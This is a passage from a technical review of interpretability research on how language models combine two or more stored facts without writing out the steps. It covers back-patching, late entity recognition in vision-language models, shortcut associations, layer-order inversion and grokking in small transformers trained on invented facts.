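Back-patching at the subject position repaired between 32% (LLaMA 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the wrong answers. At the last position, it repaired between 36% and 62%. The last position worked better in all the LLaMA models, while the subject position worked better in both Pythia models.

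These rates depend heavily on step 4. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of source and target layers, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, trying all 496 would repair 39% of the questions. Neighbouring pairs probably have similar effects, so chance would contribute less than this, but the paper has no control that measures how much. Inserting a hidden state from an unrelated question would be an obvious control.

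Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the correct answers. By the same rule, this means only that for each correct answer, at least one pair of layers left it unchanged. It doesn't show that a fixed pair of layers would repair wrong answers without damaging correct ones. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions.

The layers at which back-patching succeeded are some evidence that its successes were not pure chance. At the last position in LLaMA 2 13B, it worked best from deep source layers to shallow target layers, as the explanation predicts. The preference for deep sources is more informative than the preference for shallow targets, because any disturbance at a shallow layer leaves more layers in which the answer can change.

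At the subject position, successful back-patches mostly came from shallow layers. Back-patching runs the layers that form the bridge entity again, which could help if they formed it weakly the first time. That problem differs from forming the correct entity too late to use it. Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching in general as compensating for weak recall in shallow layers. In the wrong answers they studied, Patchscopes found the later entities in the chain less often than in right answers, including at the last position. *Back Attention* (2025) instead attributes many failures to competing predictions when the model extracts the final answer. A successful back-patch could be consistent with any of these explanations.

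### When the first hop is a picture

The first hop is unusually slow when a question is about a picture. A vision-language model turns the image into vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. If the image shows the Perito Moreno Glacier and the question is "In which country is the entity located?", the model must recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. The glacier is the bridge entity, and the first hop is recognising it in the image rather than recalling a fact.

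Venhoff and colleagues compared answers from images with answers from text in 14 models. They drew from 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia, discarded those where the model couldn't name the pictured entity, and kept 1,000 for each model. Developers had built most of the models by adding an image encoder and a connecting adapter to a text-only language model. For these, the text answers came from the original language model, which received the entity's name as text. Five models had learned from both text and images from the start, and each of these answered both versions.

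Eleven of the 14 models did worse with images, though four of those lost only two to four percentage points. The table gives accuracy in percent for half of the models, first with a direct answer and then with a chain of thought.

| Model | Text, direct | Image, direct | Text, chain of thought | Image, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
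| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large 124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Training on images could also have lowered the scores by damaging what the language model knew, but an earlier study shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked the same model each question with the entity either named or shown in an image. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 45% correctly when the entity was named and 28% when it was shown, even though the test included only entities it could identify. When asked for a person's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture, which means they had identified the bridge entity but hadn't completed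 the second step.

Venhoff and colleagues next looked for the sublayers that matter, using the three LLaVA models in the table as weak models and Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma 3 12B as strong ones. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients instead of testing every sublayer separately. They added noise to the name or image of the entity and calculated a score for each sublayer's output at each token:

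score = | G · (h_clean − h_corrupted) |

Here h is the sublayer's output, with and without the noise. G measures how quickly the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions changes as the corrupted output changes. A high score means restoring the clean output should have a large effect on the prediction.

When given text, all the language models relied on early sublayers at the entity's name and middle-to-late sublayers at the last position, which matches the results of causal tracing. When given images, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 used both, but the LLaVA models used only the sublayers at the last position.

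To find out when the models recognised the entity, the researchers trained probes to tell apart 50 kinds of object in photographs. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply only in the middle-to-late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, accuracy was high from the start. So the weak LLaVA models seem to recognise the entity only after the early layers that recall facts have run.

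However, the probes were applied to the tokens of the question, not those of the image, so they measure when information about the object reaches the question. A LLaVA model could have recognised the object earlier, at the image tokens. Cohen and colleagues found signs of this when they froze the hidden states at the image tokens through layers 1 to 20 of the 32-layer LLaVA-MORE. With one image encoder, the model could still name nearly half of the entities it normally recognised, and with another, over 30%. For these entities, the image encoder had already supplied enough information, so the delay must come partly from how the language model processes it.

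### Supplying the missing MLP outputs

If the LLaVA models fail because they miss the early recall site, supplying that site's output should help. For each of the three models, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the language model answered correctly from text but the vision-language model got wrong from the image. They saved the language model's early MLP outputs at the entity's name and inserted them into the same layers of the vision-language model. Since the image has no token for the name, they used gradients to choose a position where the insertion should favour the language model's answer.

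| Intervention | What it inserts | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen position | The language model's MLP outputs for the entity | 35% |
| Random position | The same MLP outputs | 16% |
| Back-patching | The model's own later hidden states for the image | 13% |

The 35% supports the idea that the LLaVA models lack these early MLP outputs. But the outputs may contain the fact itself, as those of an early recall site should, so inserting them can supply "Argentina" as well as the glacier's identity. The experiment therefore shows that something from the early MLP sublayers is missing, but not that late recognition is the reason.

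The difference between 35% and 16% also overstates how much it matters where the outputs are inserted. On these questions the language model's answer is correct, so the method used the correct answer to choose the position, while the random control did not. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best.

Back-patching recovered less than random patching, but this doesn't show that it works no better than chance, because the random control still inserts information about the right entity. A better control would use the MLP outputs for a different entity.

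The layers the researchers chose also put back-patching at a disadvantage. In two of the models, they copied states from layers 6–16 into layers 1–11, but their own probes could hardly read the entity in much of that source range. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, they copied from layers 27–37 into layers 13–23 of 40, so the copied states never passed through the shallowest layers, where the missing facts are supposed to be.

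Still, the 13% is relevant to the much higher repair rates for text, because Venhoff and colleagues used one set of layers for all the questions in a model, whereas Biran and colleagues could count a different pair of layers for each question. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) searched for the best source and target layers for each model and task, then used them for every question. On questions about pictured people and landmarks, accuracy rose by 0.3, 1.8 and 2.4 percentage points in three models. These gains are averages over all the questions, not just the failures, so they aren't directly comparable with a repair rate. But they suggest that much of the apparent potential of back-patching depends on choosing the layers separately for each question, which requires knowing the answer.

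Nikankin and colleagues found that back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average across their five tasks, closing about 32% of the gap with text. To test whether extra computation alone was responsible, they also applied it to text versions of the tasks, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. They conclude that image states benefit mainly because they become more like text in later layers. This is plausible, but the text scores started higher and had less room to improve.

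### Does an early start help?

Cohen and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of timing. They divided the entities by whether LLaVA-MORE could still identify them when its image states were frozen from one of the first five layers onward. The entities it could still identify were available early, which left more layers for the second hop. The table compares accuracy for the two groups with each image encoder.

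| Image encoder | When the entity is available | Text | Image | Drop in points | Drop as a share of text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The models answered more accurately from images when the entity was one they recognised early, as the timing argument predicts. But they also answered more accurately about these entities from text, where no visual recognition takes place. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar entities sooner and also know more about them, and that having more layers left after recognition helps little. The same confound could explain the difference between right and wrong answers in LLaMA 3 8B.

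Their conclusion depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. As a share of text accuracy, the drop is slightly smaller for the early entities with both encoders, so timing may have a modest benefit, though one far too small to close the gap. Either the early information doesn't reach the question in time, as they suggest, or something other than the number of remaining layers limits recall.

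The chain-of-thought results are also mixed. Late recognition should no longer matter once a model has written the entity's name. With chain-of-thought, Pixtral-Large's gap nearly disappeared and LLaVA-1.5 13B's fell from 16 points to 8. But LLaVA-MORE's gap stayed at 18 points and LLaVA-1.5 7B's grew from 11 to 17, although these are two of the three models in which the researchers traced the problem to late recognition. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the result for LLaVA-1.5 7B to less structured responses.

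### From images back to text

The delay in the LLaVA models arises because their adapters produce vectors almost perpendicular to the language model's word embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.06 to 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. The early MLP sublayers learned to respond to names as word embeddings, so the vectors they initially receive from the adapter are very different from what they learned from. Text questions don't cause this delay because "Imagine" already arrives as word embeddings.

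The bridge entity also forms much earlier in text. Biran and colleagues found it at 14% to 34% of model depth on average, whereas the LLaVA probes succeeded only from the middle-to-late layers. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP sublayers with the largest effect in causal tracing were at 29% to 48% of depth. If the other models are similar, many of them would form "John Lennon" before some of their recall layers. A late first hop could then make the second fact harder to recall, but not impossible, and a fact stored only in the first few layers would be the hardest to recall.

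The problem also doesn't affect all vision-language models. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 used the early site with images and lost little or no accuracy. In four more recent models, *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) found that 76.3% of wrong answers came from misidentifying the pictured entity. Venhoff and colleagues excluded such cases from their benchmark, so their explanation could account for at most the remaining 23.7%. These newer models also write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them a way to work around late recognition that models answering in a single pass don't have.

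For text, a direct test would supply the same bridge entity at successively later layers and identify the layer at which the model stops finding the second fact. Back-patching can't do this because states from different layers differ in content as well as in when they became available.

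## Does the bridge entity always come before the answer?

On the hop-by-hop account, a model has to form "John Lennon" before it can recall his spouse, so Lennon should become readable in an earlier layer than Yoko Ono. In the two-hop tracing experiments by Biran and colleagues, the bridge entity came first on average in all six models. But a model that goes straight from "Imagine" to Ono doesn't have to form "John Lennon", and it could produce her name at any depth.

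### Shortcuts learned from text

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked at how often training text could teach a model a direct association between the first entity in a chain and the answer. They took 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, 1,000 each with two, three and four hops, and searched Wikipedia for passages containing both.

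More than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. One question asks where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, and "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appeared together 25,834 times. A model could easily answer that without retrieving the bridge entity, Coca-Cola. Another asks for the capital of the country where the sport of Nick Rimando's position originated. "Nick Rimando" and "London" never appeared together, so a shortcut is much less likely.

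These counts show where a shortcut is available, but not whether a model uses it. Ju and colleagues therefore looked for the MLP units in GPT-J that mattered most to each answer. They used a method called knowledge neurons, which raises one unit from zero to its normal activation in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

attribution(w) = (w̄ / m) Σₖ ∂P(k w̄ / m) / ∂w

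Here w̄ is the unit's normal activation, m is the number of steps (20), and P is the probability of the right answer at a given activation. If a model answers a multi-hop question one hop at a time, it should use many of the same units that matter for the component single-hop questions.

The overlap was 3.4% when the first entity and the answer had appeared together at most ten times, and 2.9% when they had appeared together more often. With a chain of thought, the figures were 3.6% and 3.5%. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if the model used shortcuts, but they are tiny. Even complete reuse would produce an overlap of only about 10%, because the single-hop questions together activated about ten times as many units as the multi-hop question.

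Editing gives somewhat better evidence. Suppose a researcher edits a model to change the host country of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. A model that works out the continent from the country should now say that Europe will host the games, whereas a model with a shortcut may still say Asia. Ju and colleagues tried three editing methods on GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B and asked each multi-hop question in three ways. In 15% to 24% of cases, the model still gave the old answer to at least one phrasing, although it gave the new answer to every single-hop question. (The abstract describes this as about 20% of failures, but the table gives shares of all edited cases.) Models gave the old answer more consistently when the first entity and the answer had often appeared together in text.

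An edit can also fail to take effect inside a longer question, and the old answer would then survive without any shortcut. Ju and colleagues tried to confirm their explanation by setting the units that mattered for the multi-hop question to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B edited with ROME, the old answer then survived in 25% of cases with frequent co-occurrence, down from 32%. But if a unit matters because it makes the old answer more likely, setting it to zero should weaken that answer whichever route the model takes.

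### Amplifying and silencing a fact

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the same method to study each hop separately. For "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", it uses single-hop questions to find one set of units for the fact that General Motors makes the car and another for the fact about the company's chairperson. When three models received the two-hop question without a chain of thought, the average activation of these units was 8% to 13% lower than in the single-hop questions. With worked examples of a chain of thought, it was 1% to 17% higher than in the single-hop questions.

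The study then amplified the units on questions a model had answered wrongly and set them to zero on questions it had answered correctly. As a control, it did the same to randomly chosen units.

| Intervention | Units | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify: wrong answers repaired | First fact | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| | Second fact | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| | Both facts | 31% | 35% | 38% |
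| | Random | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Silence: right answers lost | First fact | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| | Second fact | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| | Both facts | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| | Random | 9% | 26% | 4% |

The rows for the first fact are the most informative. The method selects the second fact's units because they make the final answer more likely, so they could affect that answer with or without a bridge entity. It selects the first fact's units because they help produce "General Motors". Silencing the first fact's units eliminated about a third of the models' right answers. Silencing random units eliminated far fewer in Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, but the difference was smaller in LLaMA 2 7B. Many of the right answers therefore seem to depend on recalling the first fact.

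The other two-thirds survived. Some of these may be shortcuts, but silencing a few selected units may not remove a fact completely, so the survival rate doesn't measure how common shortcuts are. In the paper's example from Mistral 7B, the units appear in the middle and final layers. This fits poorly with the claim that shallow layers store facts, but it is only one example.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, tried to tell the two routes apart on individual questions. They built a dataset for each route and compared the hidden states of the subject. These states contained information related to the bridge entity in questions that required it, while in shortcut questions they resembled the states in single-hop questions. A score based on this work, the attribute rate ratio, classified the questions with about 90% accuracy. However, the labels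 come from the researchers' criteria for building the datasets, so this accuracy doesn't show how often models take shortcuts on ordinary questions.

### Accuracy without shortcuts

Another approach is to remove questions that allow shortcuts and see how many of the rest a model can answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but Johansson is American, so a model could get it right without retrieving her birth year.

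They built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude such cases:

1. They chose pairs of relations that texts are unlikely to combine, such as a person's birth year and the winner of a prize in that year, and generated about 100,000 questions.
2. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions.
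3. For each model, they excluded right answers that the model could also give when the question left out the first entity, since these could be guesses.
4. They excluded responses that wrote out the bridge entity or listed several possible answers.

They then measured what percentage of the remaining questions a model answered correctly when it knew both facts, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap. The table gives the results for the two best of the 41 models.

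| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly with a chain of thought, so the low score isn't due to missing facts. The researchers also built a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters, and accuracy on it was about three times as high on average. Filtering out the shortcuts therefore removes most of the apparent success on these types of question. Some of the drop may instead come from obscurity, because entities that never appear in the same document as the answer are probably less well known.

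The overall score is a poor guide to two-hop questions in general, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. Of the questions with a year, 4,484 ask who won a certain prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year someone was born. If the dataset had contained mostly countries and few years, the same models would have looked very good at combining facts.

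It isn't clear why countries are so much easier than years. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. They also applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often when it was a country, which suggests that many of the failures with years begin at the first hop. But Patchscopes is more likely to produce a country by chance than a particular year.

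These models date from 2024. Detkov and colleagues tested newer models, which scored higher overall. But the questions in that test covered different relations and were filtered less strictly for shortcuts, so we can't tell from the two results how much models have improved.

The best evidence that a model can combine facts without a shortcut comes from OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. Researchers tested 557 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model could recall both facts at some stage and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it learned the single facts first. The first entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training text, so a direct association between them is unlikely. These successes are few, but they show that even a 7-billion-parameter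 model sometimes combines facts it learned separately.

### Several bridge entities at once

A model may also use several candidate bridge entities at once. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of a question about the first letter of the colour of a banana. In the middle layers of LLaMA 2 13B, several colours become active, including yellow, brown and green. In the last layer, their first letters become active in a similar order of strength. They propose that the first hop produces a set of weighted candidates and that the second hop works on all of them together.

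To test this, they used 6,547 questions about celebrities' countries of birth, such as the country's capital or calling code. At each layer, they took the logit-lens scores of 117 countries and combined them into a vector A₁. The final scores of the possible answers formed a second vector, A₂. For each type of question, they then fitted a matrix Q₂ to predict one from the other:

A₂ ≈ Q₂ A₁

The same matrix has to work for every celebrity, including those not used to fit it. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, it predicted on average more than half of the variance in the answer scores. For the first digit of a calling code, it predicted 86% of the variance from layer 25 of 40 in LLaMA 2 13B. The country scores in the middle layers were also better predictors, on average, than the answers' own scores in those layers.

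Matrices fitted to real celebrities still predicted over 30% of the variance when the questions used invented names. The model has no fact to recall about an invented person, yet the countries it favours still match its answers. Shalev and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same process even when it makes up the answer.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the countries affect the answers. An Italian-sounding name could make both "Italy" and "Rome" more likely without one leading to the other. They argue that this is less plausible when several countries and their answers appear in the same order. But if a name sounds mostly Italian and slightly Spanish, separate associations would put Italy above Spain and Rome above Madrid. Invented names can carry the same associations. Models could also answer many of the dataset's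 questions through shortcuts, since Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of them.

A stronger test would involve weakening the representation of one of the less likely countries and checking whether only its capital becomes less likely. The experiments that replaced Texas with California changed one bridge entity at a time, so they don't show whether models use several together. If models do, the first layer at which Lennon becomes readable may only be the layer at which he first ranks above other performers.

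The survey by Zhu and colleagues cites the paper by Shalev and colleagues for the claim that shallow layers resolve bridge entities, but that paper reports that candidate bridge entities become active after the middle layers. The logit lens could have missed an earlier form of these candidates, but showing this would require other evidence.

### When the answer becomes readable first

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues challenge the predicted order. They used Patchscopes to trace every entity in two-, three- and four-hop MQuAKE questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly along with all their single hops, which left 408 for GPT-J (28 layers) and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B (32 layers).

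The table compares the average first layer at which the first bridge entity could be decoded at the subject position with the average first layer at which the answer could be decoded at the last position. To reduce noise, the analysis was repeated using only the 10% of each question's Patchscopes continuations that were most similar to the question.

| Model | Hops | Bridge entity, all readouts | Answer, all readouts | Bridge entity, filtered | Answer, filtered |
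|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |

In four-hop questions on Llama 3 8B, the answer appears at layer 4.24, before the first of the three bridge entities at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It shouldn't happen if the model has to work out each entity from the one before. But in two-hop questions, the answer appears on average at least four layers after the bridge entity in both models.

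But the inversion is also absent from the other averages in the table, including the one for four-hop questions on GPT-J. The one case where it appears is sensitive to the filter. When Liu and colleagues kept the most similar 10% of continuations across the whole dataset instead of for each question, the two layers were nearly the same, at 5.76 and 5.93.

Their counts for individual questions make the effect look more general. In Llama 3 8B, when both entities were decodable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. So the predicted order often fails even with two hops, although the average doesn't show this.

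Some of these cases must be noise from shallow layers, because the answers to MQuAKE questions include common names such as "English", "London" and "United States of America". For three-hop questions on GPT-J, the answer was decodable at the subject position at layer 2.55 on average, before either bridge entity. Filtering across the dataset raised that average to layer 6.28, after both bridge entities. A useful control would be to count how often Patchscopes produces the same answers from the hidden states of unrelated questions.

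Shortcuts may be a bigger problem than noise. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 (41%) of the 672 four-hop questions for which it knew every fact. None of the much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested correctly answered more than 12% of their four-hop questions, which were harder to answer through shortcuts. The two sets of questions differ, but Llama 3 8B is unlikely to be that much better at combining four facts. Many of its right answers probably came from associations such as the one between Fanta and Atlanta. If so, it isn't surprising that the answer appeared early, because the model didn't need the bridge entities.

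The inversion is therefore reasonable evidence that models don't always work hop by hop, but it doesn't show that they can combine facts in some other order when no shortcut is available.

### Recalling first and selecting later

Liu and colleagues offer a broader explanation, extending Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall. They propose that MLP sublayers in shallow layers recall many related entities, whichever hop they belong to, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them.

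Recall can happen in two ways. At "Imagine", successive layers may recall Lennon and then Ono, much as in the hop-by-hop account. Liu and colleagues call this vertical recall. At the end of the prompt, the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" are all available as context, and together they may bring up Ono without Lennon having appeared. This is horizontal recall. The probability of the answer is then a sum over the possible routes:

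P(answer) ≈ P(hops) · Πᵢ P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes

The first term is the probability of taking the hop-by-hop route, multiplied by the probability that every hop succeeds. If each hop works 80% of the time, two hops succeed 64% of the time, but four succeed only 41%. The direct route doesn't need every hop to succeed, so it should account for a larger share of right answers as the number of hops grows, which would explain why inversion becomes more common.

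However, the formula fits almost any result, since it includes both routes and doesn't fix how much each contributes. The more testable claim is that what the model recalls in shallow layers at the last position influences its answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing the direction of causal tracing. They copied one internal vector at a time from a run with noise added to the subject into the original run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They did this for hidden states and the outputs of both types of sublayer, at the subject position and at each of the last five tokens.

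In GPT-J, replacing shallow states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing them at the subject position, and the effect increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing them at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than at the subject. Replacing the output of deep attention at the last position also had a larger effect on questions with more hops, which fits the idea that attention selects the answer there.

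On average, the answer came before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3 8B, where the shallow states at the last tokens had little effect. In GPT-J, those states had a strong effect, but the answer came after the first bridge entity. If being able to read the answer early were a sign that the model uses it early, the strong effect should occur in the model where the answer came first.

The intervention also doesn't show what the shallow states contribute. Only the subject's embeddings are noisy, so replacing a state at the last position removes whatever information about the subject has already reached it. That information could be the answer, or it could be a bridge entity or the subject's name that later layers then use. To show that the model uses an early "Yoko Ono", a researcher would have to change only that entity in the shallow layers and see whether the answer changes.

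### Do more hops use more layers?

The hop-by-hop account also predicts that longer chains reach deeper into a model, because each hop has to wait for the previous one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this with MQuAKE questions grouped by number of hops and mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the later layers' contributions at later tokens. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by the size of these effects:

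depth score = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. The depth score did not rise with the number of hops, as it would have if questions with more hops relied on deeper layers. It also did not rise with the difficulty of the mathematics problems.

Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, tested how long the output depended on a given token by replacing its hidden state after a given layer with an average state that carried no specific information. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers and operators mattered until about the middle of the model, and the later steps of the calculation didn't use deeper layers. The pattern was less clear in a two-hop question, although replacing a token's state in the second half of the layers still had little effect.

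Csordás and colleagues conclude that models use the same fixed amount of computation on easy and hard problems, and do not break them into steps. They found that the second half of the layers mainly adjusts the next-token prediction. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found underused depth in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained for reasoning, but notes that the field still needs better-validated measures.

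The depth score has a serious limitation for two-hop questions. It counts only effects on later tokens, while the hop-by-hop account places the final hop at the last position, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Deep layers that recall Ono there could be essential to that prediction but hardly affect the score. Biran and colleagues found signs of such late recall in the LLaMA models.

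The test also used only 20 questions for each number of hops. Since most MQuAKE questions allow shortcuts, a four-hop question may take no more steps than a two-hop one. If models use shortcuts or broad recall, we would expect questions with more hops to need no extra depth. But finding no extra depth is weak evidence against hop-by-hop processing in questions that require it. For most pretrained models, researchers can't check the training data to find out which questions do.

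## How do models trained from scratch learn to combine two facts?

Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown training data by inventing a set of facts and training a small model only on those. They then know which facts were in the training data and which of these appeared there in combination. Because the facts are random, a name gives no hint of the answer, whereas a real name like "Giorgio Chinaglia" suggests Italy.

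Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed an experiment that several later papers reuse:

1. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own token. Every entity is the subject of 20 facts with random relations and objects, which makes 40,000 facts.
2. They divided these facts at random. The model saw 95% of them, here called practised facts, both singly and within two-hop questions. It saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only singly.
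3. They chained practised facts into two-hop questions and put some of these questions in the training data.
4. They tested the model on two-hop questions it had never seen, some made of practised facts and some of isolated facts.

With real names, a single fact would be the sequence "Imagine, performer, John Lennon". A two-hop question would be "Imagine, performer, spouse", and the model would have to answer "Yoko Ono". English would put the spouse first, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", but here the description of Lennon is complete at "performer", and "spouse" is the last position.

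### Training long past memorisation

In the main run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact. After about 14,000 steps, the 8-layer model got over 99% of its training data right, but it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of the unseen questions about practised facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on these questions rose until it was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, or more than a thousand passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

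On questions made of isolated facts, the model never improved, even after 2 million steps.

The more two-hop questions there were per fact, the sooner the model generalised. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% on the unseen questions before it had finished memorising the training data. But at that ratio the training data contained about 95% of all possible two-hop questions about practised facts, compared with about 38% in the main run, so far fewer unseen questions were left to generalise to. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the pattern. Larger models needed fewer training steps, but they also failed on isolated facts.

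### Two lookups in two sets of layers

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and activation patching to 300 training questions to see how the model answered them. After grokking, the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity in the hidden state at the first relation ("performer"). The hidden state at the second relation ("spouse") still encodes that relation. The layers above combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact.

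The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, but it had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as the model learned to generalise. So the model had first memorised the two-hop answers directly, and the readable bridge entity was a by-product. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for another 8-layer model. During the memorisation stage, the logit lens decoded 92% of the bridge entities that came from practised facts, although the model could answer almost no new two-hop questions.

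*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examined a still earlier checkpoint, after 3,000 steps. In that checkpoint, the answer became readable before the bridge entity had clearly formed, and the reason was memorisation. Liu and colleagues saw the same order in some of Llama 3 8B's answers.

It may seem odd that a model which already gets its training data right should change its method. Wang and colleagues explain the change by comparing how many facts each method has to store. With N practised facts and φ two-hop training questions per fact:

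memorising: N + φN

two lookups: at most 2N

In the main run, N is 38,000 and φ is 7.2, so memorising takes about 312,000 entries and two lookups take at most 76,000. Training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so in the long run favours the method that stores fewer entries. Grokking came sooner when Wang and colleagues increased the weight decay and later when they reduced it. Counting entries is a crude way to compare the two methods, but it explains why the ratio φ matters and the number of entities doesn't.

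### The missing second copy

The 2N in this comparison also explains the failure on isolated facts. A model needs a fact in its lower layers to use it as the first hop. It needs the same fact in its upper layers to use it as the second hop, because the bridge entity only becomes available partway up. Each layer has its own weights, so the model has to store the fact twice. Training rewards a second copy only for facts practised in two-hop questions, not for isolated ones. Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 still encoded the right bridge entity when the facts were isolated, which confirmed that the first hop wasn't the problem.

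If this is right, an isolated fact should still work as the first hop. Wang and colleagues tested only questions where both facts were isolated. Ye and colleagues also tested the mixed cases, as did *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The table gives the latter paper's results in the order the abilities appeared.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Nearly 100%, some time after memorisation |
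| Isolated | Practised | Over 80%, later still |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost zero throughout |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero throughout |

Ye and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training a model on two-hop questions in which certain facts appeared only in the first position. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts second, but its accuracy on other questions didn't drop. It also learned to use facts in the second position earlier when they appeared there more often. The model can therefore train on thousands of two-hop questions without learning to use a particular fact as the second hop.

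Results from a different task support the same explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for instance by age, and it learned to do this for isolated facts as well. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both ages at once, and one copy of each fact is enough.

### Why single facts don't reach the upper layers

Every layer takes part when a model trains on a single fact, so the upper layers could in principle learn the fact too. One reason they don't, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, is that the lower layers have already found the answer to a single-fact prompt by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output.

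Two measurements support this. A linear map from the hidden state at layer 5 predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. The researchers also blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. In layers 6 to 8, blocking attention from the relation to the subject hardly affected recall of single facts, but blocking attention from the second relation to the first reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

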